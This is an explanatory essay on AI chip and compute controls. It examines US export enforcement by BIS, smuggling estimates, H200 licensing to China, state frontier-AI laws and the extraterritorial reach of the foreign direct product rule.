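# Which level of government should enforce controls on AI chips and computing power

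## What do AI chip and compute controls restrict, and what does enforcing them involve?

Controls on AI chips and compute are government rules about who may obtain the hardware used for advanced artificial intelligence. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. The best-known rules are export controls, which require a firm to get a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave the country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on chipmaking machines the following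 year.

Export controls cover finished chips and the machines that make them. They are less suited to rented computing power, because no chip crosses a border when a company in one country logs in to a data centre in another. Separate rules don't restrict buying chips, but give a developer certain safety duties to the public if it uses more than a set amount of compute to train a model.

Several bodies could enforce these controls, from a US state to a treaty organisation. Choosing among them is harder because no single country makes everything that goes into an AI chip.

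### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs more AI chips than anyone else and pays other firms to manufacture them. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China.

Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Other tools deposit thin layers of material, etch them away and inspect the result. These come mainly from American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

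Fabrication is almost as concentrated as EUV. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could verify agreements on AI hardware. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it working. Only three companies produce this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A last manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield.

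This concentration gives considerable bargaining power to the supplier states, the countries whose firms make an input that is hard to replace in advanced chip production. It also means a regulator who wants to count new AI chips has only a handful of factories to watch.

Chips are harder to track once they are sold. American and Chinese cloud companies own most of the infrastructure, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out, but there are many smaller owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, a little over three quarters, to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unidentified owners. It is harder to find out which building the chips are in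 than who owns them. The large data centres that Epoch had located held only 15% of the total.

### Why governments reach for the chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling compute. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them. Regulators can also count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies control the supply chain.

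The comparison with data and algorithms shows that compute is the easiest of the three inputs to control, but it may still be hard to control, and controlling it may not amount to controlling what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to their approach, including progress in algorithms and hardware, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentive that any control creates for smuggling and workarounds. They also advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

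### Two ways to draw a line

A rule that covers "advanced" chips has to define "advanced" with a number. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number.

Take Nvidia's H100, the workhorse of the 2023 and 2024 AI boom. At 16-bit precision it can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, so

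TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The formula multiplies speed by bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. At 8-bit precision the H100 performs roughly 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, but 1,979 × 8 again comes to about 15,800. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting speed at a lower precision. In its October 2023 rule, BIS set the main limit for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

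TPP measures the performance of a single chip. A buyer can get the same total performance from a larger number of weaker chips, though this takes more electricity and networking, and a designer can reduce a chip's performance to just below the threshold.

The other kind of threshold counts the operations that go into training one model, from start to finish. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

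where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. That is two operations plus four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, comes to

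6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This would put it above the 10^25 line in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 line that American legislators have favoured.

People easily confuse the two measures because "FLOPS" can mean operations per second and "FLOPs" a total. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the European and American thresholds as speeds, but both are totals. The total is the speed multiplied by the running time. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a big training run, 10,000 H100s would need about 105 days to train the model above and more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations.

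### The work of enforcement

Enforcing a control consists of five tasks: writing the list of what is controlled, deciding licences, detecting breaches, punishing them, and settling disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten divide international agreements more coarsely, into rules, an institution to apply them, and technical means of checking compliance. Separating the five tasks is useful because a single authority need not, and often could not, perform them all.

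Suppose a distributor in Singapore orders 2,000 H100-class chips from an American supplier for a customer's data centre in Malaysia. The export control list determines whether anyone needs government permission for the sale. Writing that list takes engineers who understand chips and officials who can revise its technical thresholds quickly, since every new product line changes what counts as advanced.

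If the chips are on the list, an official must decide whether to grant a licence, and on what conditions. This is mostly a judgement about people, and the official needs to know who owns the customer, whether the data centre exists and has enough power for 2,000 chips, and whether the customer's other business partners are a cause for worry. Some of this information is in intelligence files that governments share reluctantly, if at all.

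After the chips ship, someone has to check that they reached their destination and stayed there. The risk is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to an unlicensed buyer or use. The traditional tool is the end-use check, an inspection of who has the item and what they are doing with it. Inspectors need the consent of the host state, the country where the chips are installed or traded, so an American official needs Malaysia's consent to inspect a data centre there. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 2,000 chips in the example would fall well below that threshold.

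Fines and prison sentences work only on offenders whom a court can reach. A government can also cut off an offender's future supplies, a threat that works only to the extent that the offender needs the goods. Enforcement also leads to disputes. A firm may contest a refused licence or a penalty, which tribunals and courts routinely handle. Two governments may also disagree about whether one of them allowed chips to be diverted, and it is much less clear who should settle that.

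Enforcing thresholds on training compute involves the same five tasks, with slight changes. A definition of which models are covered replaces the list. Some training rules require reports instead of licences. Detection relies heavily on the developer's own records, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a large model or serving many customers.

### Who could do it

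Five levels of authority could hold some or all of these tasks.

The lowest level of government involved is a state or province, such as California. The national government is the next level up and holds most of the power today. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export control list, decides licences and investigates breaches. The US government also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

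The level above a single state is a multilateral regime, in which a group of states agree on common control lists but leave licensing and punishment to each member. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items, works this way. A supranational authority has more power because its decisions bind member states or firms directly. The European Commission has this kind of power in some fields, including under parts of the AI Act.

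The last level is an international agency, which states create by treaty and which has only the powers they grant it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. No such agency exists for AI, but Bernabei and colleagues describe proposals for an "IAEA for AI" that would track the global flow of chips and check that developers use them as declared.

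### The American states

US states cannot run export controls, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. They can regulate companies that do business within their borders, and California, New York and Illinois now do so with a compute threshold. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three states have since used the same figure to define a "frontier model", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

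California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG, all three require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. The heavier duties in Illinois fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same test in California's and New York's laws. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the state's attorney general can bring a case under any of these laws, so members of the public cannot sue under them.

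It is uncertain how long the laws will last in this form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order is not a statute, and Congress had passed nothing that overrides them as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the same 10^26 threshold. One section would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which is most of what the three laws do. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since called for a federal minimum standard instead, which would allow stricter state laws to remain in force.

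Political pressure has already stopped one state bill without any statute. In early 2026, Utah's legislature considered a bill with the 10^26 threshold. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

California may go well beyond requiring disclosure. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that the state would limit self-improvement by capping the compute a company may devote to having AIs do AI research. The state would then be restricting how companies use compute, not just using it to decide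 who must file paperwork. None of this is law yet; the legislature returns on 7 December.

### How well does training compute track capability?

All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that the most capable models took the most compute to train. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, gave a strong reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal to pace AI development by how well models predict text before their later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A good number used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

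Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had estimated leading models at about 10^27 operations. If someone that close to policy could be so far off about a leading developer, regulators should not expect to judge from outside which models exceed the threshold.

Under the state laws, a model below the 10^26 threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic may still be covered, since "most" allows for some models above the threshold, and one may be enough to make a company a frontier developer. But a rival that kept every model below the threshold could match last year's best systems and owe none of these duties.

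Legislators could lower the compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 because he thought it would raise costs for smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would meet much of that objection. It would not solve the deeper problem that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

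Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses to run after training. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute on each one. So the same trained model can be more or less capable depending on how many chips its user has.

This last finding weakens the case for training thresholds but strengthens the case for controlling chips, because chip controls limit what a buyer can do with hardware at every stage, from experiments to daily use. Chatham House argues that efficiency gains have eroded the value of chip controls as well. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. But it accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's success shows that a developer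 can do a lot with fewer chips, but not how much more it would have done with an unrestricted supply.

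## How well has the United States enforced its own chip controls?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should be better placed than any other national agency to enforce chip controls, because the United States is home to the leading chip designers and several of the main toolmakers, and it can prosecute companies that need access to its market. BIS has imposed large fines and helped bring some serious prosecutions, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of chips into China. Some of the most important lapses came from political choices that more inspectors could not have prevented.

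### From licence application to penalty

Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on a licence application, it consults other departments, including Defense and State. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications for goods of all kinds and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how BIS checks buyers before and after shipment. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine. After shipment, specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky deliveries, and an export control officer visits the buyer. A specialist then rates the visit. "Unfavourable" means that there were signs of a breach, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete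 the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate. Either result should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavourable one should also start an investigation.

BIS can fine offenders directly or work with the Justice Department on criminal cases. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which means the company needs a licence to receive American goods and probably won't get one. A listing requires no trial, so it should be the quickest of these sanctions.

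### Money, officers and inspections

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. About half of the current budget pays for enforcement. The head of BIS told a House committee that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions and should be "orders of magnitude larger" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

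BIS's workload has plainly grown faster than its staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of the recent increase paid for controls on Russia and a new office for information technology supply chains. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so nobody knows how many people the job would take.

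The shortage is most visible abroad. According to a House bill published on Congress.wiki, only 11 export control officers were posted overseas in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned to them. By July 2026, there were 25 enforcement officials overseas, according to Kessler, who wanted 65. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of them, or nearly 150 checks for each of the 11 officers, about three a week. At that pace, an officer may have time to count the servers in a room, but not to find out who ultimately controls the company that owns them.

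The Inspector General's audit looked at 642 checks that BIS had approved on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. American companies made about 9.3 million exports there over the same period, so BIS selected roughly one in every 14,600. Most exports are harmless and BIS tries to select the risky ones, so that ratio is less worrying than how the selected checks were handled. Ninety-nine were still open months or years later, including 23 that officers had never carried out. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists had failed to put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

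BIS's database could not alert supervisors to overdue checks, so more inspectors wouldn't have solved the problem. Supervisors had to open each record to see whether a check was overdue, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS agreed to fix the process but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, since these checks are only one part of its enforcement. For AI chips, checks in Malaysia and Singapore probably matter more than checks in China, because smugglers have moved many of the chips through Southeast Asia.

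Penalties have grown much faster than staff. BIS reports about $324 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution for 2025, against $16 million for 2024. One case, against the chip-design software maker Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. The figures also cover all controlled exports, not just chips. BIS's list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes people who sent guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela. For chip smuggling alone, the government counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

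Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. But the biggest recent fines fell on established companies with assets in the United States. An overseas shell company can disappear without paying, so agents who catch smugglers may do valuable work but bring in very little money.

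The law also limits how much a fine can deter. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, considers the maximum too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. It is twice the value of the illegal transaction, or about $374,000 per violation. Suppose a company makes a 50% profit on an illegal sale worth V. It gains 0.5V and risks a fine of 2V. If p is its chance of having to pay the full fine, the expected cost is 2pV, which exceeds the gain only when

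p > 0.5V / 2V = 25%.

Prison and the loss of export rights add to the deterrent. Even so, a company that cared only about money would break the rules whenever it thought its chance of paying a penalty was below one in four.

### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

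Epoch combined two separate estimates. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends heavily on this last step. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists notice 80% of smuggling, the true total is 150,000 / 0.8, or about 190,000. If they notice only 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch considers that whole range of detection rates plausible and uses a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a total between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

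The second estimate starts with the dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling an average of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, this method gives 230,000 to 2.3 million chips.

Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on known cases. Averaging narrows the range, so the combined minimum of 290,000 is higher than the minimum from either method. I would not rely heavily on that figure, both for this reason and because two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the allegations, and Epoch had no court verdict on either.

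An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but this is not fully independent of Epoch's estimate because it started from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which Epoch also used. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but one would expect a gap this large from smuggling on the scale of the larger known cases.

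Few people now dispute that chip smuggling is a serious problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The controls still have some effect. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which Chinese buyers would hardly pay if they could easily get the same chips legally. *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025), by the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, credits the controls with keeping China well behind in total computing power. But he also says that TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company, a breach separate from the smuggling in Epoch's estimate.

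### Gatekeeper, Applied Materials and Megaspeed

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, broke up a $160 million network smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. Forkast, a news site, reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty. The case accounts for 1,776 H100s in Epoch's list, less than 0.3% of the median estimate of the total smuggled. The operation was a success, but BIS and the Justice Department would need hundreds of similar operations to account for the likely total.

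Applied Materials was a much easier target, because it is a large American toolmaker with a lot to lose. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS says this was the legal maximum, which implies the equipment was worth about $126 million. The case shows that BIS can impose a severe penalty on a company within its reach.

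The largest criminal case is still pending. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. That is more than 15 times the size of the Gatekeeper network.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was a test of BIS's willingness to act. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Commerce began investigating in 2024 whether some of it had gone on to China. According to the official timeline reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June. Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list the same month, and the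 Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. In the meantime, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. Prosecutors had announced no charges against it when Commerce and Justice published their timeline in mid-November.

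A lack of staff does not easily explain this delay, because investigators had already found the company, obtained records and visited it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his own department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted restrictions for months, according to IBTimes UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026). Commerce controlled the process and may have waited partly to protect the criminal case, although Megaspeed already knew from the inspection that it was under suspicion. The listing came only after reports of a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive had turned the matter into a political scandal.

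Even then, the listing may have been weak. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, criticized BIS for not applying the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. Without that rule, he argued, the company could still buy chips made outside the United States, as nearly all advanced AI chips are, unless another rule covered the sale.

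### Licensing the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second most advanced AI chip, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the policy into its regulations the following month, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meets a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP, like the H100's, is more than three times the main limit that BIS set in 2023.

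The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Because the cap rises with American sales, it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can buy. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders and that the buyer will screen its own customers.

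An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. Testing should stop a company from passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chips in China or for what. To find that out, BIS has to rely largely on the exporter's certifications and whatever checks it can make itself.

The new policy treats Chinese companies less strictly at home than abroad. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so Alibaba could find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore. BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since October 2023, yet it was still issuing guidance on them in May 2026. Renting was easier still, since Chinese companies could generally use advanced chips in foreign data centres through the cloud.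 BIS did not move to restrict this until November 2026, four years after its first broad chip controls.

Supporters of H200 sales say that a ban would help China's own chipmakers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that American sales would discourage companies such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) makes the related argument that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Nvidia stands to make money from these sales, but the argument could still be right, because Chinese companies that use Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

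Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea "a delusion", because China will pursue its own chip industry whatever Washington sells it. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, two senior Democrats in Congress, also objected on legal grounds, since the export control law sets a policy of restricting goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* reports that the Justice Department had recently described chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications".

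The Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200 even after Washington had approved some, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). This suggests that Chinese officials share Sacks's view that imports would take business from domestic chipmakers. But it also means that American sales can't keep China dependent, because Beijing can refuse them. On present evidence, Baker's argument is stronger.

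A change of policy can have a large effect. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Each approved chip is at least as fast as an H100. If all of them had arrived, they would have supplied more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

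Very few of the 879,000 approved chips reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had only just begun, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The article also reports that 272,000 of the approved chips, about 31%, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Commerce replied that it had followed the January rule, which requires officials to consider each case.

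The H200 decision was part of a pattern. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. It had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. BIS also published and then paused the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes a wider shift toward using export controls as a tool of foreign policy.

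Both the Biden and Trump administrations were strict in some areas and lenient in others, and each changed course when its priorities changed. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Under Trump, BIS granted 16 such licences from April to December 2025.

### Would another national agency do better?

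BIS alone is responsible for some of these failures. With a better database, it would have caught the overdue inspections, and with a workforce plan, Congress would know what it was paying for. Congress could raise the maximum fine. The government could also take the Entity List away from Commerce, since several other departments wanted to act against Megaspeed sooner. It has already moved some way in that direction, since the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule on remote access.

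Diplomatic incentives to relax the controls would be harder to remove. A government that wants a trade deal or a steady supply of rare earths can offer to loosen its chip controls in return, whichever department runs them. The United States has made such bargains while describing China as its main technological rival. One country's record can't prove that every government would do the same, but a country with less at stake would probably find such bargains easier to justify.

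One advantage of a national system is that other parts of the government can expose what the enforcers have done. Commerce's inspector general found the neglected checks, and a House committee published the H200 approvals. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Such exposure usually comes after the chips have gone, but it gives officials a reason to be more careful next time.

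Even with more money and firmer leadership, BIS would still depend on other governments. Its agents inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officials, and the subsidiary that reportedly kept receiving chips was in Malaysia, where BIS would also need the government's consent to inspect.

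## Can one country's rules bind chips and data centres in another?

US export law covers most advanced AI chips wherever they are, including chips made in Taiwan and owned by a Singaporean company. The US government claims this authority mainly through the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies usually obey the rule, although its basis in international law is weak. The rule gives the United States a lot of control over who can buy chips, but much less over what happens to them afterwards.

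### How a foreign-made chip comes under American law

American export law covers goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere else. It also covers foreign products if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of their value, usually 25%. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can still need a US licence.

Take an AI processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Three questions decide whether the rule covers it:

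1. Is it a listed product? For an AI chip, this depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP).
2. Is it the direct product of listed American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is?
3. Is the destination or the buyer within the rule's scope? For AI chips, the scope is now the whole world.

Almost any advanced chip passes the second test, because every leading chip factory uses American tools. A chip that passes all three is "subject to" US export rules. Whether it needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the chip stays under US rules even if a foreign company builds it into a foreign-made server.

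The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but it mattered little to the chip industry until 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. BIS extended it to AI chips in 2022 and to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

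Foreign companies do pay penalties for breaking American export rules. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36.2 million for sending Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and car software from outside the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The penalty was a quarter of the legal maximum. But Bosch had reported itself, and it has a large American business to protect, as do the American companies that have paid the largest fines.

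### Does international law allow it?

International law treats making a rule about conduct abroad differently from enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but left states much freer to make rules about events abroad. Most international lawyers still expect a real connection between the state and whatever it regulates, usually based on territory, nationality, effects or the protection of the state.

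The United States has territorial authority over chips shipped from California, but not obviously over chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. The American contribution to the second shipment may be a machine used to make those chips, which left the United States years earlier.

Washington can regulate Nvidia's sales anywhere on the basis of nationality, because Nvidia is an American company. That basis doesn't cover a Singaporean dealer who resells Nvidia's chips. To regulate the dealer on the same basis, Washington would have to treat the chips themselves as American. The European Community rejected that idea in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment they made under American licences. The Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality.

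Under the effects principle, a state can regulate foreign conduct that has direct and substantial consequences at home. The standard example is a foreign cartel that raises prices for American buyers. The consequences of a chip sale are more remote, since the buyer would have to use the chips to train a dangerous model or improve a weapon, and then someone would have to use that model or weapon.

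The protective principle, which lets a state act against foreign threats to its security or basic functions, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency, fits best. BIS justifies its latest chip rule by citing the risk that advanced computing will speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. These are serious dangers, but most computing contributes to none of them. If anything that strengthens a rival counted as a threat, the principle would cover nearly all trade, and other countries could use it too. In October 2025 China announced its own licensing rule for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended it the following month.

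During the pipeline dispute, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company refused to deliver an order because of Reagan's rules. A Dutch court found no justification in nationality, protection or effects for applying those rules to a Dutch company, and ordered the subsidiary to deliver. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, about five months after extending them. The case shows that a host state that objects strongly enough can make it illegal to comply with an American rule, though one national court's decision about pipeline equipment doesn't settle the law on AI chips, where the security argument is stronger.

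Defenders of the rule also argue that Washington is only setting conditions on the use of its technology. A factory that wants American machines can accept the conditions or buy elsewhere. This argument is fairly convincing for TSMC, which deals directly with American toolmakers, but much weaker for a company that buys a used server from a dealer and has never agreed to the conditions.

### From selling chips to renting them

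Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent from data centres abroad the same chips they needed a US licence to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and which BIS never enforced.

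Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others. Officials decide case by case, considering how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government works with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion but has not publicly explained why it chose each country.

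Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. Their suppliers instead send BIS a monthly report of who received the chips, where and when they received them, how many there were and how powerful they are. So Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia with these chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one.

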